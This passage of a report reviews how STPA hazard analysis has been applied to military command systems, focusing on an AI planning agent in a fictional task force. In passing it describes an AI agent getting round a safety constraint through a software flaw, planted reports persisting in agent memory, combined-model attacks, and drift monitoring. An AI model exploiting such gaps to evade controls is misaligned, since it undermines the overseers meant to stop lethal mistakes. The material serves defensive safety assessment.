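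The agency chose STPA for four reasons. It wanted a method that would catch dangerous interactions as well as failures, and that would guide analysts on what to look for. The method also had to cover operators, procedures, maintenance and continuing development along with the equipment, and direct effort to the areas that mattered most for safety. Pereira and colleagues found that fault trees give analysts little guidance, because what goes into the tree depends entirely on the analyst's experience. Continuing development mattered because the agency planned to keep adding weapons, including an airborne laser.

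The analysts joined late, when little of the design could still change. They started from the programmes' existing hazard lists and did not expect to add to them. For each control action that could contribute to a hazard, they searched the project's records for evidence that engineers had required a safeguard, built it and tested it. Where the safeguard was missing or too weak, they recommended a design change, a new maintenance or test procedure, or a workaround for operators. A headquarters whose network is already running could follow the same steps. For constraint C-1, the task force's analysts would look for the written requirement, the sensor manager's code and the test result, and would record a gap in any of the three as a finding.

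Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and that the agency used the results to plan safeguards. The agency assessed two successive configurations, and its analysts update the diagrams and worksheets when the system changes. But the public account uses the fictional interceptor as its worked example, so it includes no real hazards, count of findings or named design changes. It is good evidence that a defence agency relied on STPA for a serious decision, but poor evidence that STPA found anything the older methods would have missed, since only the people who produced the result vouch for it. The published method also has no step for considering an enemy's actions, so the agency used STPA, not STPA-Sec.

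### Radars, aircraft and drones in theses and student projects

*Using a System-Theoretic Approach for Cyber Mission Assurance* (Kim, 2023), a thesis written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Stuart Madnick, examines a Canadian over-the-horizon radar that serves a command network. The radar bounces radio waves off the upper atmosphere to detect aircraft far beyond the line of sight. The thesis starts from the needs of the joint US-Canadian air defence command, which wants to detect threats earlier.

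A radar of this kind issues few commands that could hurt anyone. It provides feedback, so the most important unsafe control actions are those of the commanders who use its picture. They might fail to send fighters, for example, because an attacker had hidden an aircraft from them. This makes the radar a useful case for studying command networks, where much of the equipment exists to inform other people's orders. There is no public sign that the Royal Canadian Air Force changed the radar because of the thesis.

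Two other MIT theses, both supervised by Leveson, concern aircraft. Horney (2017), in *Systems-theoretic process analysis and safety-guided design of military systems*, applied STPA throughout the life of a future military aircraft, from early hazard analysis through the choice between designs, the organisation of the work and developmental testing to operations. Most published cases cover only one of these stages. Because the aircraft was an example, the thesis shows that STPA fits each stage but not what it would have saved.

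Johnson's 2021 thesis, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, analysed an arrangement much like the task force's, in which one person supervises several drones. Automation handles the low-level control because people can't fly many aircraft by hand at once. Johnson found that earlier hazard analyses of such systems mostly used traditional techniques, which couldn't handle the complexity and gave no guidance for early design. The thesis applied STPA to a model of the system, traced how each hazard could arise and turned the results into design recommendations. Nobody has reported building a system from them. The Software Engineering Institute later ran a wargame in which a team of attackers faced a similar arrangement with an AI agent in the middle.

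The US Air Force Academy produced two demonstrations. In *A STPA-Sec Case Study* (Sayers, Feighery and Span, 2020), two cadets and their instructor spent a semester applying STPA-Sec to a fictional small drone. They held working sessions with drone operators and other experts, and wrote security requirements for the drone's functions, architecture and detailed design. They chose the earliest stage of development because designers have the most options then. Someone securing a drone already in service can usually only add protection around its parts.

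A year later Feighery, by then an officer, worked with engineers from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, to analyse a much larger system. *STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design* (Feighery, Reule and colleagues, 2021) examines the Defense Department's model for a software pipeline, the chain of people and tools that plans, builds, tests, releases and monitors software. ("DevSecOps" is short for development, security and operations.) The paper lists three losses, five hazards and 67 control actions, spread over nine phases of work and eight kinds of performer. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 268 table entries.

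They presented one control action, security monitoring, in detail. Monitoring is unsafe if it is missing or late while someone does something unauthorised, if an attacker can read or alter it, or if it uses up the pipeline's computing resources. In the loss scenario, an adversary learns how the monitoring works and manipulates it to get in unnoticed. Two of the resulting constraints can conflict, because monitoring must never stop but must also stay below a resource limit. An attacker who floods the pipeline with activity could force the operators to break one of them. Thomas's check for contradictions would detect this conflict, and the team would then have to decide which constraint takes priority.

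Feighery and colleagues used a streamlined version of the method because the pipeline was so large, and they left the controllers' process models until someone applies the analysis to a specific system. They say the analysis will produce meaningful requirements only then. The three losses (stakeholders' trust, operational needs and critical data) are also general, because analysts can't list "death of friendly troops" as a loss for a generic pipeline that might deliver either a canteen menu or a launcher's software. Still, an AI agent reaches a headquarters through a pipeline of this sort, and one of the five hazards, software that passes through when it shouldn't, would cover a tampered model.

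### Functional Mission Analysis

The US Air Force has probably used Young's ideas most widely under the name Functional Mission Analysis-Cyber (FMA-C), a procedure that base-level units use to work out which computer systems their missions depend on.

Obruba (2016), in *Breaking Stovepipes*, a paper for the Air War College, states that FMA-C derives from STPA, citing an article by Young and Leveson and notes from a course Young had taught that month at an air base in South Korea. An undated biography, Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, credits Young with creating both STPA-Sec and FMA-C, and calls FMA-C "a modified version of STPA-Sec". Young had already applied STPA to cyber mission assurance in a workshop poster, *Cyber mission assurance using STPA* (2012), the year before he and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec. According to the biography, the Air Force made FMA-C the standard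 mission analysis for all its new Mission Defense Teams, the small groups that defend a unit's weapon systems against cyberattack, and its chief information officer required every cyber professional to learn it.

All this evidence comes from Young, who also advised Obruba's paper. Young invented the method, so he is a good source on its origin, and its derivation from STPA-Sec is fairly certain. It is harder to establish how much of STPA-Sec he kept, because none of these sources sets out what he changed, though the published examples give some idea.

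In Obruba's example, an enemy shuts down an airfield's generators over the network, so a returning fighter cannot land. Analysts start with the wing commander's mission, "generate strike sorties", then identify the functions that serve it and the people and equipment behind each function. (A wing is a large Air Force unit, usually built around one type of mission.) They find that engineers had networked the generators to save energy and staff, which does nothing for the mission. The commander can accept the risk of the network connection in peacetime, and in war can disconnect the generators and bring in another team to run them by hand.

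Ungerman (2016), in *Achieving Mission Assurance Against a Cyber Threat with the Defense Acquisition System*, another Air War College paper, wanted every major weapon system to go through such an analysis before each development milestone. A former test pilot, he assumes that the enemy will get into the system and asks what the pilot needs to "fight hurt". He suggests that if the F-16 fighter's most important task is hitting moving ground targets, its head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot, may not be critical, in which case the Air Force should spend nothing on protecting it. He concedes that the F-16's systems are so tightly connected that a weakness in one may affect all of them.

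In both examples the analysis runs from the mission to functions to equipment, and neither includes a table of unsafe control actions. Without one, an analyst can miss important differences between failures of the same equipment. If the head-up display goes dark, the pilot notices and uses other instruments, but if it shows a believable wrong altitude, the pilot could die. A list of essential equipment can miss this difference, which an analyst using STPA would identify by examining how the pilot could come to hold a false belief.

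The same applies to the task force. Starting from "keep the outposts supplied", an FMA-C team would trace the mission to the truck routes, then to the tool server and the screens in the cabs, and would defend those well. But the team might never record that the agent can send a genuine route order that takes the trucks within range of enemy weapons.

Ungerman's best example fits STPA better than it fits a list of equipment. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight in Seville after three of its four engines lost power because their calibration data was missing. He argues that the designers should have made take-off impossible without that data, which would have saved four lives. This safeguard is a constraint on a control action, and it would work whether a technician forgot the data or an attacker deleted it.

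### What happened in the units

Units given standard training did not always use the method regularly. Air Force CyberWorx's *Functional Mission Analysis for the Air Force Cyber Squadron Initiative* (2017) came out of a week-long workshop with more than 40 people from the Air Force and industry. The workshop was held because only a handful of the pilot units had carried out and sustained the analysis in the 2016 fiscal year. The Mission Defense Teams belonged to communications squadrons, but the missions they had to analyse belonged to other units, which had little reason to give them time. Teams had no common format for their results, so each started from scratch. Participants found the training too academic to put into practice. They recommended that wings take ownership of the analysis and that a travelling group of experts help new teams.

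RAND, a research organisation that works under contract for the Air Force, looked again three years later in *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment* (Snyder, Mayer and colleagues, 2021). The researchers held 37 interviews in 16 units in the first half of 2020 and did a structured analysis of the 27 with commanders and Mission Defense Teams. Three of the units were air operations centres, which write and run the orders that assign missions to aircraft and are about as close to a pure command network as an air force has.

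The teams credited FMA-C with giving them an operational mindset, which meant thinking about the mission before the network. But the course lacked realistic cases, and Snyder and colleagues report that this made it "nearly useless" for mapping a unit's own mission. One team recalled that the classroom example was a lift opening and closing its doors, and said its wing had "more than elevators". Teams listed FMA-C among the things that helped them, but commanders seldom mentioned it. When asked what their mission was, only two teams talked about defending the wing's mission, and most of the others listed their activities. One commander asked how he could know whether his team was effective.

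Units with networked systems, including the air operations centres, got more help from the teams' training as a whole than units with aircraft did, because the curriculum and tools assumed ordinary internet technology. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to analyse a headquarters.

Snyder and colleagues recommend that a separate group in each wing take over mission mapping from the Mission Defense Teams, which would then only defend systems. The group would draw and maintain the maps with FMA-C or something similar. Carter and colleagues had brought commanders into the War Room for much the same reason, that technicians working alone don't know which losses matter. RAND also wanted better examples in the course, quality checks on finished maps, and temporary field teams to help units, which the 2017 workshop had already proposed.

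Snyder and colleagues warn that their interview sample shows the range of opinions and can't be generalised to the whole Air Force. They recorded what people thought of the analysis and did not test whether a finished map had helped anyone stop an attack. The programme was also new and changing, and the training may well be better now. Together, the two studies show that units struggled for years to move from a simple worked example to their own mission. A headquarters that sends two officers on an STPA course may therefore not have a control structure the next month.

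Air Force test engineers have tried STPA. *AFIT hosts Cybersecurity and Safety Technical Interchange meeting*, in the Dayton Daily News, covered the service's first meeting on the subject. The 138 attendees, most of them online, heard about the method and about pilot programmes at several parts of the Air Force Test Center. The test engineers presented their results there, but the article does not include them.

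### Software with AI inside

The US Army has come closer than the Air Force to applying STPA to AI. The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command must certify equipment as safe before soldiers receive it. The office expects to certify AI systems that suggest, decide or act, as long as a person can override them. The planning agent would be among the systems that act, since it sends 48 order-unit pairs unprompted, and the operations cell can suspend it. Mutuel, who briefed on the office's work, says in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that the existing requirements are probably unsuited to such systems.

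Her office chose STPA because it lets specialists in safety, cybersecurity, software and human factors work together on one model instead of each producing a separate analysis. The Army usually assesses the risk of a piece of equipment apart from the risk of the operation that uses it. These risks are harder to separate for software that learns from data, because its safety depends on where and how a unit uses it. The Army had some familiarity with the approach, as its aviation and missile research centre had supported *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson.

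The office applied the approach to the Army's planned family of new helicopters and to "launched effects", small drones that aircraft release in flight. Mutuel reports that the analysis identified missing interfaces, or connections the system needed but the design lacked, and generated test cases that several disciplines could use. She doesn't name the interfaces or say whether the Army added them. In February 2024 the Army cancelled the scout helicopter whose missions the office had used to identify stakeholders.

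That list of stakeholders includes the joint force commander, the tactical commander in the command post, planners, aircrew, remote operators, maintenance staff, scouts on the ground, pilot instructors and noncombatants. The analysis therefore covers the command post as a source of losses and orders, although the certified product is the equipment. In a slide about a controller that handles several robots, she asks where the "system under analysis" is. An analyst of an AI agent has to answer the same question before drawing the control structure.

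Mutuel advises practitioners that the team matters most. It needs an experienced facilitator and people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training, with the participants changing from step to step. The office has begun to revise its software safety regulation to cover AI, though Mutuel does not say that the new version will require STPA. She concludes that methods like STPA offer "an avenue but not a complete solution", a more modest claim than most accounts of STPA make.

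MITRE has done similar work for the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) examines a language model that retrieves documents before answering. In its fictional case, an intelligence analyst questions the model and passes the answers to senior leaders. Charnetzki and Pomales reduced the possible hazards to six scenarios and rated each for how likely the technology was to produce it and how badly it would hurt the mission. Only one scenario, a poor answer that nobody notices, rated high on both. They rated the scenario where a user can't correct a poor answer as unlikely but serious.

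For each scenario they suggest several tests, including some that don't need access to the model's internals, because military testers often get little access to a supplier's model. These tests are the most directly usable part of the work. For example, in the scenario where a poor answer goes undetected, testers with full access can measure whether the system retrieves the right documents, while those without it can check whether real users notice planted mistakes.

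Charnetzki and Pomales begin differently from STPA. They say that listing hazards from a blank page is slow and difficult even for experts, so they took hazards of generative AI from existing publications and fitted them to a standard diagram of a user, a model and a decision. This saves time but loses some of the benefit of starting from the losses of a particular mission, since a danger that no earlier publication mentions is unlikely to appear among the six. The model in their diagram gives no orders. A person reads its answer and acts on it, as happens when the planning agent proposes an engagement. The analysis therefore does not cover the agent's orders to drones and trucks.

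### Leveson on nuclear command and control

Leveson does not believe that analysis can make every system acceptable. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues for keeping AI entirely out of the networks that carry warnings of nuclear attack to national leaders and launch orders back down. The essay does not report an STPA study, but it is relevant to how far any such study can be relied on.

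She starts by noting that none of the false alarms in the past 50 years led to a loss, and she gives most of the credit to very conservative engineering. To prevent accidental detonation, designers avoided software and relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation means that barriers keep stray energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means that the arming signal has a pattern stray energy can't imitate. Inoperability means that vital parts stop working in a fire or a crash before the barriers fail.

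Newer systems contain more code than anyone can test exhaustively, and they can cause a loss even when every part meets its requirements. Leveson thinks it is unrealistic to expect leaders to give up enough functions to solve the problem, so she recommends reducing complexity as far as possible and using stronger methods of analysis, including her own. Under her recommendations, designers would use software only where no more dependable hardware could do the job, and would not use AI at all. She writes that nobody can establish that AI is trustworthy now or in the foreseeable future, even with the new methods, so a completed STPA study would not change her position on AI.

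Her historical evidence is weaker than her engineering argument. Fifty years without a catastrophe could reflect good design, or mediocre design and good luck, and there have been too few serious incidents to tell which. She also doesn't discuss putting an AI system behind a simple device that limits what its orders can do. Her three principles are barriers of this kind, since they hold whatever the rest of the weapon does, and constraint C-1 does the same for the planning agent.

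That reply covers orders but not information. Suppose an AI system sorted the warning data and wrongly reported a large attack. A leader might then give a valid launch order, and no barrier could stop it without also stopping a justified launch. The task force has the same weakness in the fires cell, where a mistake could destroy a hamlet. With nuclear weapons, there may be no chance to learn from the first mistake, so her ban seems right for such a network. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but that doesn't answer her, because she was asking for proof that a system will stay within its limits.

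### Command networks and single platforms

| Work | Kind | What it analysed | Command network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Official assessment | Missile defence system, late in development | Yes |
| Functional Mission Analysis, as Snyder and colleagues found it | Official, in routine use | The missions of Air Force units in service | Yes, at three air operations centres |
| Mutuel | Official, early use | Planned Army aircraft and drones | Partly: command posts are stakeholders |
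| Kim | Thesis | Canadian long-range radar | Partly: a sensor that serves one |
| Horney | Thesis | Future military aircraft | No |
| Johnson | Thesis | One operator with several drones | No, though close to one cell of a headquarters |
| Sayers and colleagues | Demonstration | Invented small drone | No |
| Feighery and colleagues | Demonstration | Generic software pipeline | No |
| Charnetzki and Pomales | Demonstration | Fictional language-model tool for analysts | No |

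Official work has examined command networks in more depth than theses and demonstrations have, partly because of access. A student can easily invent a drone to analyse, but modelling a realistic headquarters requires knowing who may order what, which armed forces rarely publish. The two clearest command-network cases have the most limited public findings. The Missile Defense Agency published a fictional example, and the evidence from the air operations centres concerns people's opinions of a course.

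There appears to be no public analysis of an AI agent that sends orders inside an operational command network. The missile defence assessment predates such agents. Mutuel's work covers AI, but in equipment still under development, and Charnetzki and Pomales's model only answers questions. The wargame comes closest because its agent commands drones, but the teams resolved most of their attacks on paper. Armed forces may have done such analyses in secret. Agent Network became public only in 2026, so an open study of it might not have appeared yet.

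Defence organisations can publish examples of the analysis even when their real systems are secret. Pereira and colleagues published part of a worksheet for a fictional interceptor. It covers only one command, but in enough detail for others to learn the method and criticise it. The Pentagon could do the same for an agent by publishing an invented tool menu, the unsafe control actions found for it and the safeguards chosen, without revealing which orders its real agents can send.

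## Judging a finished analysis and keeping it current

The official who must accept or reject an analysis often had no part in making it, and has only a diagram, some lists and some tables to judge it by. The four checks below work best in order, because a careful record of tests is of little use if the analysts chose the wrong losses to prevent.

### Four checks, in order

The commander must have agreed to the list of losses the analysis aims to prevent. The list should carry the commander's name, a date and a ranking of the losses, since the task force may one day have to choose between silencing its radars and detecting approaching aircraft. The analysis fails this check if the list names only the office that bought the system, or if every loss concerns equipment because nobody represented the villagers.

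The official should then match losses with hazards in both directions. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, used STPA to plan test flights of a remotely piloted model airliner. If a hazard leads to no loss, they conclude that the hazard isn't real or that a loss is missing. A loss without a hazard is an equally serious problem. The task force's L-4 covered captured information from the start, but no hazard did until the analysts added H-8. Late additions like this are reassuring, because a list that never changed after the first meeting suggests that nobody went back to it. The flight testers started with five hazards and added two in later rounds.

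Next, the analysts must have examined every control action, which the official can check by counting the table entries. The task force's 25 kinds of control action should give 100 entries. A blank cell is a failure, and so is a run of cells marked "does not apply" with no explanation.

Counting can't show that the analysts started from the right 25 kinds of control action, so the official should compare the rows with the diagram and the permission settings. The task force's table fails this check because the person who edits the tool server's menu belongs in the diagram but has no row. Adding "change the menu" brings the table to 26 kinds of control action and 104 entries. One of the new entries would cover an administrator who leaves drone recall on the agent's menu by mistake.

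The official should also ask which entries the analysts deleted. McCafferty and Bumgardner report 73 unsafe control actions for 33 control actions, but the numbering in their tables reaches 89. They removed one entry, in which the ground station gives control to the guidance computer without first switching it on, because several people would have to make mistakes at once. Removing such an entry saves effort on a test flight, but it would be a reason to reject an STPA-Sec analysis, because an attacker can cause several failures at once.

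Each unsafe control action must then lead to a hazard and to a constraint. The six entries that the task force wrote out in full give a mixed result:

| Entry | Hazard | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 (sends away a patrol's only drone) | H-1 | C-1 | Complete |
| UCA-2 (leaves that drone's camera in the wrong mode) | H-1 | An alarm, but no rule about who must respond | Incomplete |
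| UCA-3 (turns a radar before another sensor takes over) | H-4 | None | Missing |
| UCA-4 (sends loaded trucks within reach of weapons) | H-3 | C-2 | Complete |
| UCA-5 and UCA-6 (propose or keep open a strike on the wrong place) | H-2 | C-3 | Complete |

The analysts had suggested that the sensor manager might already prevent UCA-3, but they neither proved this nor wrote a constraint, so the official should send the analysis back until they do one or the other. The official should also reject constraints that are too vague to test, such as "The agent must respond in a timely manner", and constraints that only the agent enforces.

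Finally, someone must have tested each constraint on the real system. The analysis fails this check if the evidence for a constraint is a specification or a simulator run, or if the test is older than the latest software update. Documentation can easily be wrong. The flight testers disagreed with their own documentation about whether a command to roll the aircraft also moved its flaps. The engineer who had programmed the controller then acknowledged that the command was in the code but had been disabled.

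For C-1, a tester would log in as the agent and try to send away a patrol's only drone, at a time when no patrol depends on it. The sensor manager is ordinary software and should refuse every time. Testing the agent itself takes many runs, because Richard and colleagues point out that agents' success rates vary a good deal when they repeat an identical task. Even if the agent behaves properly in 20 of 20 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the agent fails most.

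### A safety standard that asks for probability

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and probability from A (frequent) to F (eliminated), so 1A is the worst rating. STPA links every unsafe control action to a loss, which determines the severity. Leveson and Thomas deliberately left probability out of STPA because a figure would suggest more accuracy than anyone has.

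A new planning agent has no record from which to estimate a failure rate, and an enemy who studies the network doesn't attack at a steady rate. For *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT thesis that the Army's aviation and missile centre supported, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 people who manage risk across the Defense Department. They found that managers of experimental programmes would have to make up failure estimates, and that some staff prepared risk briefings to "make the boss happy". Even a serious estimate can be badly wrong. Two airliner batteries malfunctioned in 2013, within 52,000 flight hours, although the forecast was one failure in 10 million.

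Their alternative keeps the standard's matrix but replaces probability with the strength of the safeguards. A design change that makes the cause less likely earns three points, a way of detecting the cause and responding earns two, and training or procedures earn one. Each kind counts only once, so the maximum is six, and a separate category covers causes that the designers have removed altogether. Gregorian and Yoo pair each score with one of the standard's probability categories, so that a programme can still fill in its form. Applied to UCA-1, the scale gives:

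| Safeguards in place | Score | Probability category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Frequent |
| Officers train to check that patrols have cover | 1 | Probable |
| The training, and an alarm when a patrol loses its drone | 3 | Occasional |
| C-1 alone | 3 | Occasional |
| C-1 and the training | 4 | Remote |
| C-1, the alarm and the training | 6 | Improbable |

One weakness of the scale is that it gives C-1 the same three points as the alarm and some training combined, even though C-1 stops the order and the alarm sounds only after the drone has begun to leave. Gregorian and Yoo chose evenly spaced points because they are easy to use, and concede that a steeper scale might be more accurate. With their example of 1, 5 and 15 points, C-1 would score 15 and the alarm plus training would score 6.

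A more serious weakness is that safeguards earn points for their type, whether or not they work. The sensor manager's labelling flaw let the agent get round C-1, yet the score would still have been six. Something an enemy can do at will should not be called "improbable". The thesis also assumes that a programme adopts every safeguard the analysts recommend. In its worked example, a hypothetical military helicopter, 16 of 39 sub-hazards were counted as eliminated, although nobody had built anything. An official can largely correct for this by giving points only to safeguards that have passed a test on the real system.

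The severity score has its own problem. The assessors judge how bad the outcome would be with each safeguard in place, then average the results and round down:

severity = ⌊(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*⌋.

Gregorian and Yoo give the example of a path on a cliff. A guard rail leaves any fall catastrophic (1), while a safety net makes it negligible (4), so the average is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or critical. Adding two warning signs, each of which leaves a fall at 1, lowers the average to 1.75, which rounds down to catastrophic, so the signs make the path look more dangerous. It would be simpler and safer to use the worst loss that could still happen if the safeguards failed.

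They expect some people to manipulate the scores, and recommend that those who design the safeguards should not rate the severity. The official should also get the agreement of whoever formally accepts risk for the programme before relying on the substitute, because the standard's definition still refers to probability. A note beside the matrix should explain that the letter reflects safeguards, not frequency. Ordinary probabilities remain useful for parts that wear out, such as the batteries in the patrols' trackers.

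### What flight testers learned

The flight testers' aircraft was a model of an Airbus A320 at about one-eighth scale, with six electric propellers and a ground station for a crew of four. McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and video tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA. Their first analysis was difficult, and the whole process took significantly longer than the test hazard analysis that flight testers normally use. They expect later analyses to go much faster, and advise including at least one person on the team who has done STPA before.

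Evidence on how long STPA takes compared with other methods is mixed. In the Stuttgart experiment with students, STPA was the slowest method. However, Gregorian and Yoo cite a presentation on electric vehicles in which fault tree analysis took twice as long as STPA and gave worse results. The time probably depends largely on how far each team takes the analysis, since nobody can say when a list of loss scenarios is complete.

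Most of the early effort went into the control structure. The team started from the engineers' block diagram, and its first attempt looked much the same. It showed a "Datalink Management Unit" as a controller, for example, until the designers told the team it was a network switch. The team needed several more versions and long conversations with the designers to reach a useful diagram, and by then it had discovered that many of its assumptions about the aircraft were wrong. McCafferty and Bumgardner consider the shared understanding gained in these sessions a critical by-product, and warn that people who miss them can't easily pick it up afterwards. An official can therefore check the attendance list, because if the planning agent's operators never came, the diagram probably reflects the supplier's idea of how they work.

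Leaving out probabilities also meant that the team could no longer dismiss an entry because "the operator would never do that" and had to consider when the operator might.

Because the analysis came after the aircraft's design was fixed, most of the safeguards were checklists, crew procedures and simulator practice, though the team did get some changes to the operators' displays. Procedures of that kind earn a single point on Gregorian and Yoo's scale. A headquarters that analyses its planning agent before writing the tool server's menu can leave an order off the menu altogether. If it does the analysis afterwards, it may only be able to remind officers to watch for that order.

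McCafferty and Bumgardner conclude that STPA is very effective for highly complex systems and that teams should weigh this against the time it takes. They believe it found risks that the usual method might have missed, but they didn't apply both methods and count the risks each found. Their advice still seems sound for a command network. STPA is worth the effort when several controllers share drones, trucks and radars, but probably not for a single new radio.

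### How a control diagram goes out of date

An accepted analysis describes the network as it was when the analysts finished. From their 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions that AI agents weaken. Testers assume that they can bound a system's behaviour and list its inputs, and that its connections stay fixed. They expect repeated trials to behave alike, old results to hold until someone declares a change, and the system's objective to stay the same. They also assume that parts behave as tested once they are joined, and that a person can supervise the whole system.

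Of everything in a control diagram, the arrows depend most on connections staying fixed. An agent that can add tools and subagents after certification gains authority while it runs, and the approved diagram no longer shows everything it can order. Richard and colleagues describe a fictional coalition in which another country's AI system joins a shared planning layer. Technically this only adds a connection, but it changes who exchanges information with whom, and it alters the boundary that had settled what each country was responsible for.

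Testing a newly added agent alone isn't enough. In one experiment, an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately. Those models were not part of a command system, but the result is a good reason to test the planning agent and any helper together.

An agent's memory can make an analysis out of date even when the control diagram hasn't changed. Testers normally treat old results as valid until someone declares a new version, so nothing prompts a new test if an agent that keeps notes starts to behave differently on the same software. In another of their fictional cases, which involves no change of version, an agent maintains a picture of the sea for a group of warships and passes it from one watch to the next. It doesn't mark which parts are observations and which are its own inferences, so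 the officer coming on duty can't tell how far to trust the picture.

Suppose the planning agent also keeps notes, and after a month of quiet nights it records that the eastern valley is safe after dark. Later shifts inherit that conclusion as if a patrol had reported it. In the diagram, the agent's beliefs come from unit positions, intelligence reports and order status. The notes are another source, supplied by the agent itself, so they need their own arrow. A planted report can survive in the notes after an officer has corrected the original. Richard and colleagues point to research in which old and updated memories were stored together and the system failed to determine which to use. Wiping the notes at every shift change would solve this but remove much of the reason for having them.

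One remedy they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and regularly give it a sample of the orders and reports the working agent receives. If the two begin to make different choices, the working agent's notes are a likely cause. The comparison has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. It should also use the original copy, not last week's behaviour, because a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow drift. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a difference should count, and many of the methods they survey are recent proposals that no one has tried in command and control.

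### Events that should reopen the analysis

Richard and colleagues would reopen approval when the group of agents changes or when its behaviour measurably shifts. The task force has had enough problems of its own to add several more events:

| Event | What may be out of date | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a tool, account or permission | Arrows and order-unit pairs | New table rows; try every pair again as the agent |
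| Another agent or an allied headquarters joins | Who controls whom | Diagram, combinations of orders, tests of the whole group |
| The supplier changes the model or its instructions | The agent's decisions | Repeated test runs |
| The agent's choices depart from those of the frozen copy | Its process model | Review of its notes; scenarios about false beliefs |
| The mission, area or list of units changes | Losses, hazards and contexts | Commander's agreement; context tables |
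| Officers stop refusing requests | The value of approval gates | Planted bad requests in an exercise |
| A flaw appears in a program that enforces a constraint | Test results | Tests of every constraint it enforces |
| An order in the log has no arrow, or a patrol has a near miss | Possibly everything | Diagram first |

Few of these events require a full new analysis. A supplier's update to the planning agent doesn't alter the sensor manager's rules, so C-1 needs only a quick retest. Adding an allied headquarters, however, could change half the diagram. Richard and colleagues also mention medical devices, whose makers can agree on a limited range of changes with the regulator in advance. The task force's official could similarly approve up to ten more drones of the same type, provided the analysts update the count and add the drones to the sensor manager's rules.

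Some changes won't be on the list, so each acceptance should have an expiry date and name an officer who is responsible for whatever the tests couldn't settle. If no one has done a review by that date, the agent should need approval to send orders until someone does.

### Letting a language model do the analysis

Repeating this work is tedious, and several research groups have used language models for parts of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, describes a tool that drafts a whole STPA and tries to catch the mistakes language models tend to make. Without these checks, a model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or belongs to another industry. It may also write a constraint too vague to test, skip one of the four types of unsafe control action, or express more confidence than is justified. Without a record of what the engineer asked and which model answered, nobody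 can trace a mistake to its origin.

In this tool, ordinary software rather than the model creates a cell for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each cell with an entry or a reason why none applies. Automatic checks then flag words such as "adequate", claims such as "certification-ready", unverified standards and missing statements of the analysis's limits. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer justifies overriding them in writing.

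The researchers first tried models from five companies on a car's emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system. Given the same instructions, the models averaged between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The researchers also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes. Detailed rules for safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

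In the second experiment, specific rules improved the model's output by the researchers' own marking scheme, but this doesn't show that the analysis is right. No safety engineer scored the same analyses, and the researchers call that the most important check still outstanding. Without it, we can't tell whether the model that listed 183 unsafe control actions was thorough or just wordy, or whether the one that listed 45 missed something important.

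Such a tool also makes the official's second check, that the analysts examined every control action, easier to pass than it should be. The model drafts the control structure from an engineer's description, so an order missing from the draft gets no cells in the table. One company's model returned eight answers that broke off partway, and the tool marked those cells "not applicable". The tool recorded the fault, but a reader who sees only the finished table could mistake those entries for judgements. When a model has done the drafting, the official should ask for the reason behind every cell marked "not applicable".

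A headquarters could reasonably let a model draft the table and look for gaps in one that people have written. The commander still has to agree on the losses to be prevented, and testers have to try the constraints. The operators should draw the diagram themselves, since much of what the flight testers gained came from arguing over theirs. The model should also run on the headquarters' own secure machines, because a finished analysis lists ways the task force's soldiers could be killed. The research tool sends its requests to commercial models through an outside service [H-8].
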